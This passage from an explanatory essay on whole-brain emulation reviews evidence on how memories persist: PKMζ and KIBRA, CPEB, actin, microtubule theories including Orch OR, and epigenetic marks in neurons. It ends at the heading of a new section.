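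Researchers applied ζ-stat to slices of mouse hippocampus three hours after inducing LTP. The strengthened synapses returned to their original strength over the next four hours, while a separate set of synapses in the same slice did not change. In another experiment, LTP had not returned four hours after the researchers washed the drug out. They then injected the drugs into trained mice. The table lists the number of mice that received the drug, followed by the number of controls.

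| Memory | Drug and time of injection | Normal mice | Mice without PKMζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock zone | ζ-stat, 1 day after training | Lost (11, 11) | Kept (8, 5) |
| Avoiding a shock zone | K-ZAP, 1 day after training | Lost (6, 8) | Kept (6, 6) |
| Avoiding a shock zone | K-ZAP, 4 weeks after training | Lost (9, 7) | Not reported |
| Fear of a tone | ζ-stat in the amygdala, 2 days after training | Lost (10, 11) | Kept (9, 13) |
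| Fear of a place | ζ-stat in the hippocampus | Kept | Kept |

This is much better evidence than the ZIP experiments, because the drugs had no effect on mice that lacked their target. If the drugs had erased memories by poisoning neurons, they should have erased them in both kinds of mouse. The result for fear of a place also shows that normal mice can keep some memories without the two proteins binding.

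Binding alone would not solve Crick's problem, because a pair eventually separates and its members then degrade quickly. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, argue that the pairs must join into clusters of at least three. When a cluster loses one molecule, the rest can hold its place for a new one. In structures predicted by the program AlphaFold 3, K-ZAP blocks the site where a pair forms, while ζ-stat blocks the site where pairs join together. If clusters maintain old memories, ζ-stat should erase those memories too, and it erased a four-week-old memory in a test with five mice per group. The shape of the clusters is still only a prediction.

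Sacktor and Fenton co-wrote all five of these papers supporting PKMζ, so replication by other laboratories would be valuable. The drugs may have made the memories inaccessible without destroying them. In the experiment by Ryan, Tonegawa and others, mice that seemed to have forgotten their training froze when light activated the tagged cells. Repeating that test after ζ-stat would help settle the question.

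Even if the theory is right, an emulation might not need a count of PKMζ at every synapse. The 2024 paper notes that the amount of PKMζ rises with the degree of synaptic strengthening, so measuring synaptic strength might capture most of the same information. The overall level of KIBRA could also matter. According to *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* (2026), deleting the protein impairs spatial memory in mice, and so does raising it to about two and a half times the normal amount. Variants of the KIBRA gene are associated with differences in human memory, but an emulation could represent a person's variant with one setting for the whole brain, as with COMT.

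### CPEB proteins that copy their own shape

Another proposed solution to the turnover problem involves CPEB, a family of proteins that control when a synapse makes new proteins from messenger RNA. Some CPEB proteins can change shape and clump together, and the clump makes new copies of the protein take on the same shape. Prions, the infectious proteins that cause mad cow disease, spread in a similar way. A clump at a synapse could therefore last much longer than any of its molecules and keep the synapse supplied with the proteins that make it strong.

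Kausik Si, Susan Lindquist and Eric Kandel proposed this idea in 2003, after finding that a CPEB protein from *Aplysia* behaved like a prion in yeast. When Si and Kandel later used an antibody against the protein's clumped form in *Aplysia* neurons, synapses still strengthened, but the change did not last as long as usual.

A 2013 study found that mice without CPEB3 had better hippocampal memory than normal, but Kandel's group reported in 2015 that deleting the gene for CPEB3 impaired the maintenance of LTP and spatial memory. The two groups deleted the gene in different ways, and related proteins may have compensated for its loss here too. If CPEB clumps maintain human memories, an emulation might represent the clumps with one on-or-off value per synapse.

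### Actin and the size of spines

Actin gives a dendritic spine its shape. Actin molecules join end to end into filaments, which gain molecules at one end and lose them at the other. Most of the actin in a spine's filaments turns over within about a minute, so the filaments are even less permanent than the proteins around them.

When a synapse undergoes LTP, calcium triggers rapid rebuilding of this skeleton. The protein cofilin cuts existing filaments, creating new ends that can grow. The Arp2/3 complex, a group of seven proteins, attaches to the side of a filament and starts a branch. The growing network pushes the membrane outwards and the head of the spine swells. Other proteins then stabilise the filaments, and over the next hour or more the synapse's scaffolding expands, making room for more AMPA receptors. *CaMKII as a Multimodal Signalling Hub in Neural Connectivity and Vulnerability*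 (2026) attributes part of this process to CaMKII, which acts on cofilin and on α-actinin, a protein that links filaments together.

In 2004, Haruo Kasai's group used a laser to release glutamate beside individual spines in slices of rat hippocampus. Small spines grew and stayed larger, and their responses to glutamate increased. Large spines swelled only briefly. The growth depended on actin assembly.

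Researchers usually block actin assembly with latrunculin, a drug that binds to free actin molecules so that they can't join a filament. In living rats, latrunculin left the early phase of LTP intact but impaired the late phase. It seems to disrupt only some established memories. In 2014, Courtney Miller's group injected it into the amygdala of trained rodents, and the animals lost their association between a place and methamphetamine. Memories of foot shocks and food rewards survived the same treatment.

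Other experiments suggest that spine growth matters most while a memory is stabilising. Khalaf and Gräff describe one in which researchers increased the activity of MEF2, a protein that restrains spine growth, in part of the mouse cortex. Doing this one day after fear training prevented new spines from growing and stopped the memory from stabilising, but doing it 42 days after training had no effect. MEF2 controls many genes, so the lack of new spines may not fully explain the memory impairment, but the timing agrees with the latrunculin results.

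An emulation that learns would therefore need a rule for how spines grow, but probably not a map of their filaments. The filaments in a scanned spine would have replaced their molecules within minutes if the brain had stayed alive. The size of the spine persists, and an electron microscope can already measure it.

### Deliveries along microtubules

Neurons make many of their proteins in the cell body, which can be far from the synapses that use them. Motor proteins carry receptors, mitochondria and messenger RNA along microtubules that run through the dendrites and axons. Dendrites use some of that RNA to make proteins locally.

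Microtubules mostly stay in the dendrite's shaft, but a growing one sometimes enters a spine for a few minutes. Only a small share of spines contain a microtubule at any moment, and microtubules enter more often when the spine's synapse has recently been active. Calcium and actin help guide the microtubule in, and motor proteins can then deliver cargo along it directly to the synapse. In cultured neurons, suppressing microtubule growth can make spines smaller or reduce the amount of scaffolding protein they gain.

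Transport affects learning by controlling when supplies arrive and which synapses receive them. A model could represent this with a delay and a limited supply of new protein for each branch, without tracking any individual microtubule. (The claim that microtubules also process information is a separate one.)

### Equal strength, different futures

The strongest reason to capture more than synaptic strength is that synapses of equal strength can change differently. Tsokas and colleagues' double-deletion experiment is an artificial example. Twenty minutes after strong stimulation, slices lacking both enzymes showed about as much LTP as the controls, but three hours later only the controls still had it.

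Normal synapses can differ in this way too. Abraham and colleagues describe a process called synaptic tagging and capture. Weak stimulation strengthens a synapse for a few hours at most, but also leaves a temporary molecular tag. If strong stimulation elsewhere on the same neuron triggers the production of new proteins within a few hours, the tagged synapse can capture some of them, and its strengthening then lasts. In one test, researchers grew an *Aplysia* sensory neuron with connections to two motor neurons. One pulse of serotonin at a connection normally strengthened it only briefly, but when the other connection received five pulses, both stayed stronger.

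A scan made just after the weak stimulation would show the synapse's strength but not its tag. Without the tag, the change would fade in the emulation, even if the original brain would have kept it. Tags last only hours, and Sandberg and Bostrom already expect amnesia for the period just before a scan, so this loss would be small, but missing hidden states that change more slowly would matter more.

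In 2005 Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed a model with such states. Each synapse is either weak or strong, and has a hidden level of stability. Repeated strengthening moves a strong synapse to deeper levels, where it is harder to weaken. In one version, an event that could weaken a synapse always does so at level 1, but the probability halves with each deeper level, reaching 1 in 16 at level 5. A strong synapse at level 5 therefore has about a 52% chance of staying strong through ten such events, while an equally strong synapse at level 1 would become weak at the first.

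Fusi and his colleagues wanted to explain how a brain can learn quickly without quickly overwriting what it knows. Synapses that change easily can store new memories but soon lose them, while synapses that resist change have the opposite problem. Hidden levels allow the same synapses to do both. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Fusi proposed a version with continuous values, which behaves like a row of connected beakers of water:

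*Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)*

Here *uₖ* is the water level in beaker *k*, *Cₖ* is the beaker's width, and *gₖ* is the width of the tube to the next one. The level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength, and experience adds or removes water there. The other beakers are hidden variables that fill slowly when the strength stays high for a long time, then help restore it if a brief event lowers it. If each beaker responds four times more slowly than the one before, ten of them can cover timescales from a minute to six months.

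Nobody has shown that real synapses follow either model, or matched the hidden values to particular molecules. Clusters of KIBRA and PKMζ, clumps of CPEB and the size of the scaffolding are all candidates. But the models show that complicated effects of a synapse's history could depend on about ten numbers instead of thousands of kinds of protein.

### What to measure and what to replace with a rule

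A builder would need to measure each synapse's size, and probably its receptors as well. The number of AMPA receptors would improve the estimate of strength, and comparing it with the number of NMDA receptors would identify silent synapses. Measuring one or two other molecules would be worthwhile if they predicted a synapse's stability better than its size did. To test this, researchers could follow living synapses of equal size for several weeks and see whether the amount of bound PKMζ, for example, predicted which ones changed.

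A learning rule could probably replace the remaining machinery in an emulation. Its inputs would be local calcium, voltage and neuromodulators. Its state variables would be the synapse's strength, a short-lived tag, a few slower measures of stability, and a supply of new protein shared within each branch or cell. CaMKII, cofilin and the motor proteins would affect the rule's parameters without appearing in it. Experiments on other brains could supply those parameters if they covered each main type of synapse.

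The slow variables are the hardest part, because they would have to come from the individual brain. If a scan could not detect them, a builder could estimate them from the size of each spine, since large spines seem to change less readily than small ones. With these estimates, the emulation would start with the right memories, but some would fade sooner and others later than they would have in the original brain. Because the scan destroys that brain, researchers could not check which memories it would have kept, only whether the emulation forgot at a rate normal for its species.

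## The view that microtubules process information

Microtubules carry supplies to a neuron's synapses, and an emulation could represent this transport with a delay and a limited stock of new protein. A small group of researchers thinks microtubules do much more. In one version, chemical patterns on a microtubule's surface store memories, and the microtubule may also compute with them. In another, microtubules are quantum computers, and consciousness depends on them. A neuron could store data on its microtubules without quantum computing, so evidence for one version isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

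A microtubule is a hollow tube about 25 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) wide. Its wall is made of pairs of tubulin proteins, one α and one β, called dimers. Each dimer is about 8 nm long. The dimers join end to end in chains, and 13 chains side by side form the tube. Neighbouring chains are slightly offset, so the dimers form a skewed hexagonal lattice. The brain contains about 10¹⁹ dimers.

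Almost all complex cells have microtubules, so proponents have to explain why microtubules would support thought in neurons but not in liver cells. They reply that neurons arrange their microtubules differently. In most cells, microtubules constantly grow and fall apart. In dendrites they are short, point in both directions, and have proteins such as MAP2 that link them together and keep them stable.

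### Memory written by CaMKII

In *Cytoskeletal Signaling*, Craddock, Tuszynski and Hameroff (2012) try to explain how memories last when synaptic proteins wear out. They propose that CaMKII, the enzyme that calcium activates when a synapse strengthens, records the event on nearby microtubules. An active CaMKII molecule extends six arms on each side, each of which can attach a phosphate group to another protein. In computer models, the six arms on one side spanned about 20 nm, which matched a ring of tubulin dimers on the microtubule lattice. The arms' positive charges also lined up with negative charges on the tubulin.

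If each arm either adds a phosphate or doesn't, one CaMKII molecule can write six bits, or 64 patterns. If an arm can tag either half of a dimer, each of the six sites has three options, which allows 729 patterns. Tubulin can also form a second type of lattice, in which eight dimers surround the central one. Six arms can tag either half of up to six of those eight dimers, which allows 5,281 patterns, or a little over 12 bits. Craddock and colleagues calculate that writing at the maximum rate in every neuron would use only about 2% of the brain's energy.

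The models show that the molecules could fit together, but not that CaMKII encodes information in microtubules in a living neuron. In experiments, CaMKII adds phosphates to free tubulin, which stops it from assembling into microtubules. The exact sites where the phosphates attach are unknown, though one likely site is buried between the two halves of the tubulin dimer.

Newer experiments on CaMKII cause more trouble for the proposal. They suggest that lasting LTP needs only the phosphates CaMKII attaches to itself, which would mean synapses can stay strong without CaMKII phosphorylating tubulin. A defender could say that the microtubule record is separate from LTP, but Craddock and colleagues meant it to explain how a cell regulates its synapses over the long term.

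Turnover is a problem for tubulin too, since enzymes remove its phosphates and cells replace the tubulin itself. Craddock and colleagues suggest that the record could be transferred to tougher filaments inside the neuron, but that would require some way to copy the pattern.

The neuron would also need a way to read the pattern. Craddock and colleagues list six possibilities, including that the phosphates could determine where linking proteins attach, steer motor proteins towards particular synapses, or form logic gates for signals that travel along the lattice. *Internal Clocks, mGluR7 and Microtubules* proposes that Dam1, a protein complex that yeast cells use to attach chromosomes to microtubules, could slide along the tube and read roughly six dimers at each step. Nobody has shown that any of these mechanisms turns a stored lattice pattern into a change in a neuron's firing. Smythies (2015),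 in *Off the beaten track*, notes that motor proteins already travel along microtubules, and that it is unclear how this traffic would interact with electrical or chemical signals there.

Steering deliveries seems the most plausible of the six, because motor proteins have to be routed through branching dendrites. It would also be the easiest to emulate, because a builder could record which synapses receive more supplies and leave out the pattern that directs the supplies there.

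### Orchestrated objective reduction

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist and co-author of the CaMKII proposal, developed the quantum version in the 1990s. They call it orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

Penrose's reason for wanting such a theory starts with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can nevertheless see that these statements are true, so their understanding can't come from following rules, and no computer program can reproduce it. He therefore looked for a physical process that no computer could simulate, and proposed that one occurs when a quantum system goes from a combination of possible states to a single definite state. The usual objection is that a mathematician can only see that such a statement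 is true by knowing that the rules are consistent, and human brains may follow rules whose consistency humans can't check.

Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, and earlier papers by the theory's supporters describe roughly these steps:

1. Each tubulin has at least two possible states. According to quantum mechanics, it can also be in a superposition, which is a combination of both.
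2. Many tubulins join in one shared superposition and interact in a way that amounts to a quantum computation. A gel of actin around the microtubules shields them from their surroundings.
3. The combined states place mass in slightly different positions, so they curve space and time differently. Penrose holds that this makes the superposition unstable, and that it collapses by itself.
4. The collapse leaves each tubulin in one definite state and is itself a moment of conscious experience. The gel turns liquid, the new tubulin states influence the neuron, and the cycle starts again.

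The time before the collapse is

*t = ħ / E*

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is the gravitational energy of separating the two arrangements of mass. A larger superposition has a larger *E* and collapses sooner. Ma and Wang report that a collapse after 25 milliseconds, which would match a common 40-per-second brain rhythm, requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. If *E* is proportional to the number of tubulins, a single tubulin would take about 16 years to collapse.

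### How long a superposition could last

Most physicists would expect the surroundings to destroy the superposition long before gravity could. If a charged object is in two places at once, nearby ions respond differently to each position, and the two possibilities soon stop behaving as one quantum state. This process is called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long it takes in a microtubule:

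*τ ≈ a³ √(mkT) / (N g q² s)*

Here *a* is the distance to the nearest ion, *m* is the ion's mass, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. *N* is the number of charges in superposition, *q* is the size of each charge, *g* is the constant for electrical force, and *s* is the distance between the two positions. Tegmark obtained about 10⁻¹³ seconds for about 1,000 charges, an ion 26 nm away and a separation of at least the microtubule's width. Thoughts take between a hundredth of a second and a second, which is at least ten billion times longer.

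In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong theory. He considered an electrical disturbance in two places at once along a microtubule, whereas Orch OR proposes a superposition of two states of the tubulin itself, between which each atomic nucleus shifts by only about its own width. This makes the separation *s* roughly ten million times smaller. The three also treated tubulin as an electric dipole instead of a bare charge and allowed for shielding by water. They calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, or up to a tenth of a second if an actin gel keeps other ions away.

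Most of the increase comes from the change in *s*. An atomic nucleus is about 100,000 times narrower than an atom, and it is hard to see how such a small shift could affect anything else in the cell. If the two states differed by the width of an atom, which is closer to what a useful change in a protein's shape would require, the same equation would give only 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ seconds without the gel.

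Hagan and colleagues also pointed out that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, the opposite of what experiments show. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, replied that the formula is an approximation that fails near absolute zero but can still hold at body temperature. They estimated that superpositions in microtubules last 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, depending on the type of interaction. They concluded that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, although they think some other quantum process might contribute to consciousness.

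In 2009, Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues objected on biological grounds that tubulin in a microtubule does not switch between two shapes in the rapid, coherent way the original theory required. They also argued that no known physical mechanism could make the proposal work. Supporters now generally describe the superposed states as vibrations of electric dipoles inside tubulin, which avoids the first objection but not the second.

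Newer versions of Orch OR also involve much faster collapses. Ma and Wang describe one in which the superposition lasts only 10⁻⁷ seconds, which is easier to reconcile with decoherence. But a faster collapse requires a larger superposition, in this case about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or all the tubulin in at least ten million neurons. Proponents then need to explain how a quantum state could spread across so many separate cells.

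Tegmark also gives an argument that does not depend on the details of microtubules. If different patterns of firing correspond to different experiences, any quantum process that contributes to experience must interact with neurons, and this interaction would cause decoherence. The proposed solution in Orch OR is that an actin gel forms during the computation and dissolves afterwards. Actin gels form and dissolve in neurons, but nobody has shown that they isolate microtubules well enough to protect a quantum state.

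### Evidence from anaesthesia

The experimental case for Orch OR relies heavily on anaesthetics, because they remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain working. Volatile anaesthetics bind to tubulin, among many other proteins. They are more potent the better they dissolve in oily substances, and *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* takes this as evidence that they act in oil-like pockets inside proteins such as tubulin. If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, drugs that stabilise microtubules might make animals harder to anaesthetise.

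In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight male rats. They repeatedly gave the rats 4% isoflurane and measured how long each took to stop righting itself when turned on its back. After three to six sessions, they injected each rat with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, and continued the sessions for about three weeks. After the injection, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the righting reflex (95% confidence interval 37 to 109). Seven of the eight took longer, and the standardised effect size was very large, at 1.9.

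The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug. However, every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so growing tolerance to isoflurane could have caused the delay. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance would add at most 40 seconds. But when they excluded eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the drug's effect fell to 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance of that size could explain nearly all of it. Four other rats that never received the drug also became slower, by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, though over a longer period. Some of the researchers' other estimates showed no tolerance. A group of rats on the same schedule with no epothilone would have shown whether tolerance caused the delay.

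Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, found the opposite effect with the closely related drug epothilone D. They gave it to 12 mice every day for two weeks, which made the mice easier to anaesthetise. Half the treated mice lost the righting reflex at 0.75% isoflurane, compared with 0.97% for untreated mice. Paclitaxel, another stabiliser, made mice slightly harder to anaesthetise (1.05% against 0.98%), but drugs of its class generally reach the brain poorly. Morphine had a larger effect than paclitaxel (1.16% against 0.97%), and it has many effects apart from any on microtubules.

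Supporters have nonetheless treated the mouse study as a replication. Ma and Wang write that it "broadly replicated" the rat result, and *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, describes it as dramatic confirmation that drugs acting on microtubules affect anaesthesia. The study does support that general claim, but it doesn't support the prediction that stabilising microtubules protects against anaesthetics, because the stabiliser most similar to the one in the rat study had the opposite effect. It doesn't disprove the rat result either, since the species, doses and measurements differed.

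Isoflurane also has better-established targets. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* reports that it acts mainly by strengthening the current through GABA-A receptors, which inhibit neurons, and that certain mutations in those receptors weaken its effect. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* identifies another target, a channel that releases calcium inside cells. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes evidence that isoflurane interferes with mitochondria, leaving synapses short of energy. Supporters of Orch OR correctly reply that no single receptor explains every anaesthetic, but this may be because anaesthetics work in several ways.

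Even proof that microtubules contribute to anaesthesia would not show that they compute. Khan and colleagues accept that anaesthetics acting on microtubules could disrupt transport inside the cell, which could weaken synapses and reduce brain activity. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* explains that anaesthetics can also destabilise microtubules indirectly, by increasing the number of phosphates on tau, a protein that normally stabilises them. An emulation that included the effects on synapses would not need to represent the microtubules.

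### Light and vibration in microtubules

Some researchers have looked directly for quantum effects in microtubules. In 2023, Kalra and colleagues used light to excite tryptophan, one of tubulin's building blocks, in microtubules outside the cell. The energy travelled about 6.6 nm, further than they expected from random hopping between molecules. Ma and Wang report that the anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate significantly shortened that distance. In 2024, Babcock and colleagues reported that large networks of tryptophan in microtubules could emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect called superradiance.

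These experiments weaken the claim that warm proteins can't show any quantum effects. But 6.6 nm is less than the length of one tubulin dimer, and the energy lasted only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Orch OR requires a superposition that spans billions of tubulins and lasts until gravity collapses it. Neither experiment tested whether the effect carries information or occurs in a working brain.

Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has come closest to linking microtubules with firing. Khan and colleagues describe the group's recordings from cultured neurons, in which very fast oscillations attributed to microtubules tracked the cells' firing better than the membrane voltage did. The group also reported that electromagnetic waves at the microtubules' own frequencies changed the voltage difference between neighbouring neurons. Ma and Wang consider this important support but say other researchers still need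 to independently confirm it and establish whether the oscillations meet the theory's quantum conditions. Classical objects can also vibrate at particular frequencies, so the oscillations alone don't favour the quantum version.

### What an emulation would have to compute

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain's neurons contain 10¹⁶ microtubules. They start from 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre of tissue and an average length of 769 micrometres, and assume that neurons fill a thirtieth of the brain. For a brain of normal size, those figures give about 4 × 10¹¹ microtubules, so their estimate seems to be more than 20,000 times too high.

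Suppose microtubules are quantum computers and each one stores a single qubit, the quantum version of a bit. Writing out the full state of *n* qubits on a classical computer can take 2ⁿ numbers, which for just 300 qubits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No classical computer could write out the full state of billions of qubits. Sandberg and Bostrom also consider a version in which only microtubules in the same cell share a quantum state. An emulation would then need 10¹¹ connected quantum computers with 130,000 qubits each.

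Tuszynski estimated that if microtubules compute classically, those in the brain hold 10¹⁹ bytes of memory and perform 10²⁸ operations per second. That is one byte and a billion operations per second for each of the brain's 10¹⁹ tubulins. An exascale supercomputer performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the emulation would need ten billion of them.

If the lattice only stores memories and rarely changes, the emulation would need enough computer memory to hold the lattice's state, but not the processing speed to update it constantly. The main difficulty would then be scanning. A scanner would have to find phosphate groups, each a few atoms across, on individual dimers throughout the brain. That is close to level 10 of the scale of detail, where a model includes the positions of single molecules.

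Sandberg and Bostrom object that a large brain seems unnecessary if each cell has so much computing power. On Tuszynski's figures, one neuron would perform about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Neurons use a lot of energy, so it would be strange for evolution to produce 86 billion of them if a few could do so much. Supporters of Orch OR could answer that a collapse within 25 milliseconds needs the tubulin of thousands of neurons. The classical version has no such requirement, so the objection is stronger against it.

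Sandberg and Bostrom also think that quantum computation in the brain would rule out the scanning methods proposed so far, but this may be too pessimistic. Even in Orch OR, each superposition lasts less than about a second, and anaesthesia is supposed to prevent superpositions from forming. Yet patients wake up with their memories and personalities, so these must be stored in a more durable form, which a scanner could in principle record.

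Running the emulation could be harder than Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, because a quantum computer might not be enough. Given unlimited time and memory, a classical computer can calculate anything that a standard quantum computer can. So if Penrose is right that human understanding can't be computed, an emulation would need hardware that undergoes the same gravitational collapse as the brain. Rosa and Faber's alternative replaces that collapse with ordinary decoherence, which would remove both this requirement and Penrose's claim about understanding.

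The evidence does not justify including either kind of microtubule computing in an emulation now. A builder could include microtubules' effects on transport and then test whether anything was missing. If Penrose's argument is right, an emulation on a conventional computer would lack some of the original person's mathematical understanding, however accurately it copied the synapses. If an emulation of a mathematician could follow and judge new proofs as well as the original person had, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

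## The view that memories are held in the cell nucleus

A neuron constantly replaces its synaptic proteins and tubulin, but it keeps the same DNA for life. *DNA methylation-mediated control of learning and memory* traces the idea that DNA stores memories to J. S. Griffith and H. R. Mahler, who proposed it in 1969. On this view, learning changes the epigenetic marks that influence which genes a neuron uses, without changing the DNA sequence.

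Researchers have made three claims about these marks. A neuron may need to change them to form a memory, they may keep a memory stable once it exists, or they may hold the memory's content, such as which place is dangerous. The evidence is good for the first claim, fair for the second and weak for the third. Only the third would require a scanner to read the marks in every neuron in detail.

### Epigenetic marks and how activity changes them

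DNA winds around groups of eight proteins called histones, forming chromatin. Where chromatin is tightly packed, the cell's machinery can't easily reach the genes to copy them into RNA. Enzymes called acetyltransferases attach acetyl groups to histones, which generally loosens the chromatin, and deacetylases remove them. Histones can also carry methyl groups, which increase or reduce a gene's activity depending on where they attach.

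In DNA methylation, an enzyme attaches a methyl group to the DNA, usually where the base cytosine comes just before guanine. This often silences a nearby gene. Each site has a matching site on the opposite strand, so if the cell repairs one strand and loses the mark there, an enzyme can copy it back from the other. This works like the tagged pairs of proteins that Crick had imagined. Robin Holliday argued in 1999 that this copying would make methylation a stable store for memories. But neurons can also remove methyl groups, as they would have to if the marks were to record new experiences.

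Cells also make non-coding RNA, which does not carry instructions for a protein. Some of these molecules block the messenger RNA of particular genes, and others can change the epigenetic marks on DNA.

When a synapse is active, calcium enters the cell and sets off reactions that activate CREB, a protein that turns genes on. Other proteins travel from the synapse to the nucleus and also turn genes on. The first genes to respond include *c-fos*, which experimenters use to tag active cells, and *Arc*, whose protein adjusts the number of AMPA receptors at synapses. CREB works with CBP, an enzyme that adds acetyl groups to histones, so activity can change these marks as well as the genes' output.

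Genes can respond quickly by the standards of a cell. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) cites an experiment in which nicotine raised *c-fos* activity tenfold within five minutes in cells that were developing into neurons. But people often recall a fact in under a second, so a brain can't read a memory from its DNA at the moment of recall. If the marks do hold content, the neuron must already have converted that content into something that acts faster, such as ion channels or synapses.

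### Blocking methylation

The first strong evidence that memory needs DNA methylation came from rats that learned to fear a chamber where they had received shocks. Miller and Sweatt (2007), in *Covalent Modification of DNA Regulates Memory Formation*, found that training increased the activity of genes for methylating enzymes in the hippocampus, and drugs blocking those enzymes prevented the memory from forming. Khalaf and Gräff explain that the drugs worked when given right after training but not six hours later, and that the treated rats could learn normally when trained again.

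In untreated rats, training added methyl groups to the gene for PP1, an enzyme that suppresses memory, and silenced the gene. Training also removed methyl groups from *reelin*, a gene that supports synaptic change, and made it more active. These changes reversed within about a day, so they can't be the lasting record of the memory. *Epigenetic Mechanisms of Learning and Memory* (2020) describes methylation as having two roles, a brief one in the hippocampus during learning and a longer-lasting one in the cortex.

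The evidence for the longer role comes from a 2010 experiment by the same laboratory. After fear training, the gene for calcineurin, another enzyme that restrains memory, gained methyl groups in the rats' prefrontal cortex and kept them for at least 30 days. A month after training, the researchers injected methylation blockers into part of that region, and the rats showed much less fear. They tested three drugs, each on 7 to 14 rats. Outside the brain, two of the drugs work only in dividing cells. Mature neurons don't divide, so the third drug's result is the most informative.

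Other rats received the blockers one day after training, before the memory had come to depend on this region. They remembered normally both the next day and a month later, so the drugs had not simply damaged the tissue.

The researchers also examined a stretch of the calcineurin gene with 59 possible methylation sites. More than 80% of the copies they sequenced had no methyl groups, and the few marks in trained rats were scattered at random. Discover's *Do Genes Remember?* concludes that the marks reduced the gene's activity and did not encode information, and that the memory was probably in the connections between the affected cells. The result doesn't require a code, but it doesn't rule one out either, because a code that differed from cell to cell would also look random in a mixed sample of tissue.

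Work on land snails also suggests that methylation maintains a memory that is at least partly held elsewhere. *DNA Methylation Inhibition Reversibly Impairs the Long-Term Context Memory Maintenance in Helix* (2023) reports that a methylation blocker impaired an established memory. A reminder restored the memory if it came within 48 hours of the drug, but not later. Something must have preserved the memory during those two days, though it could have been methyl groups that the drug had not affected.

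### Choosing which cells join a memory

Chromatin also affects which neurons take part in a memory. In *Chromatin plasticity predetermines neuronal eligibility for memory trace formation*, Santoni, Astori and colleagues (2024) found that neurons of the same type in the mouse amygdala differed in how tightly their chromatin was packed. The neurons that became active during fear learning had more acetyl groups on their histones. Using a virus to give some neurons extra acetyltransferase made them more likely to join the memory, and reducing the enzyme kept neurons out of it.

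The extra enzyme made neurons more excitable and gave them more spines, according to *Writing the Engram* (Tarulli, Toscano‐Rivalta and colleagues, 2025). The mice also had a stronger fear memory for up to eight days, and silencing the altered neurons with light prevented recall. Tarulli and colleagues describe a similar result for DNA methylation. Extra methylating enzyme in the dentate gyrus made neurons more excitable and more likely to join a memory, without changing the total number that joined.

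Johannes Gräff, who led the amygdala study, said in Neuroscience News' *Epigenetics Unlocks Secrets of Memory Formation* that the findings "move away from the dominant neuroscientific view", which focuses on synapses. The findings show that the nucleus influences where a memory is stored. But the epigenetic marks were in place before the mice learned anything, so they could not have held the memory's content. The marks seem to act through excitability, which an emulation should record for each neuron anyway.

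### Editing the marks on one gene

Drugs that block methylation affect thousands of genes at once. Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, changed the marks at a single site, the stretch of DNA that controls *Arc*. They used a version of the gene-editing protein Cas9 that finds its target but can't cut it, and attached proteins that either close or open the chromatin at that site. Only neurons in the dentate gyrus that had been active around the time of fear training made the editing protein. Control mice received the same protein without a guide to *Arc*.

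| Change to *Arc* | Edited mice | Controls | Fear in the edited mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made less active around training | 9 | 9 | Lower |
| Made more active around weak training | 11 | 9 | Higher |
| Made more active, but with no shock | 8 | 9 | No different |
| Made more active from four days after training | 10 | 9 | Higher |
| Made less active from four days after training | 12 | 16 | Lower |

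The effect was also reversible. In 15 other mice, the researchers opened the chromatin at *Arc* after training and tested the animals' fear. They then gave eight of the mice a protein that pulls the editor off the DNA. Fear fell in those eight by the next test, but not in the other seven.

This is good evidence that marks on one gene can control how strongly a mouse expresses a memory, even several days after it forms. In the test without a shock, the mice had more *Arc* activity but no fear of the chamber, so the mark strengthened an existing memory without supplying its content. *Arc* protein acts at synapses, which is probably where the edit had its effect. Coda and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one site, in one brain region and one task, using only male mice. They also used one-sided tests for some of the main comparisons, which make statistical significance easier to reach.

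A less selective experiment gave similar results. In *Manipulating Engram Histone Acetylation Alters Memory Consolidation* (2025), Watt, Glauser and colleagues tagged neurons that were active during training and gave them either extra acetyltransferase or extra deacetylase. Mice given the acetyltransferase remembered better than controls (12 in each group), and mice given the deacetylase remembered worse (8 against 9 controls). With more acetylation, a larger share of the tagged neurons became active again at recall, although the total number of active neurons was about the same. Open chromatin may therefore make it easier for a memory's cells to reactivate. This study and those by Santoni and Coda and their colleagues all came from Gräff's laboratory, so replication elsewhere would be valuable.

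### Gene activity days and weeks after learning

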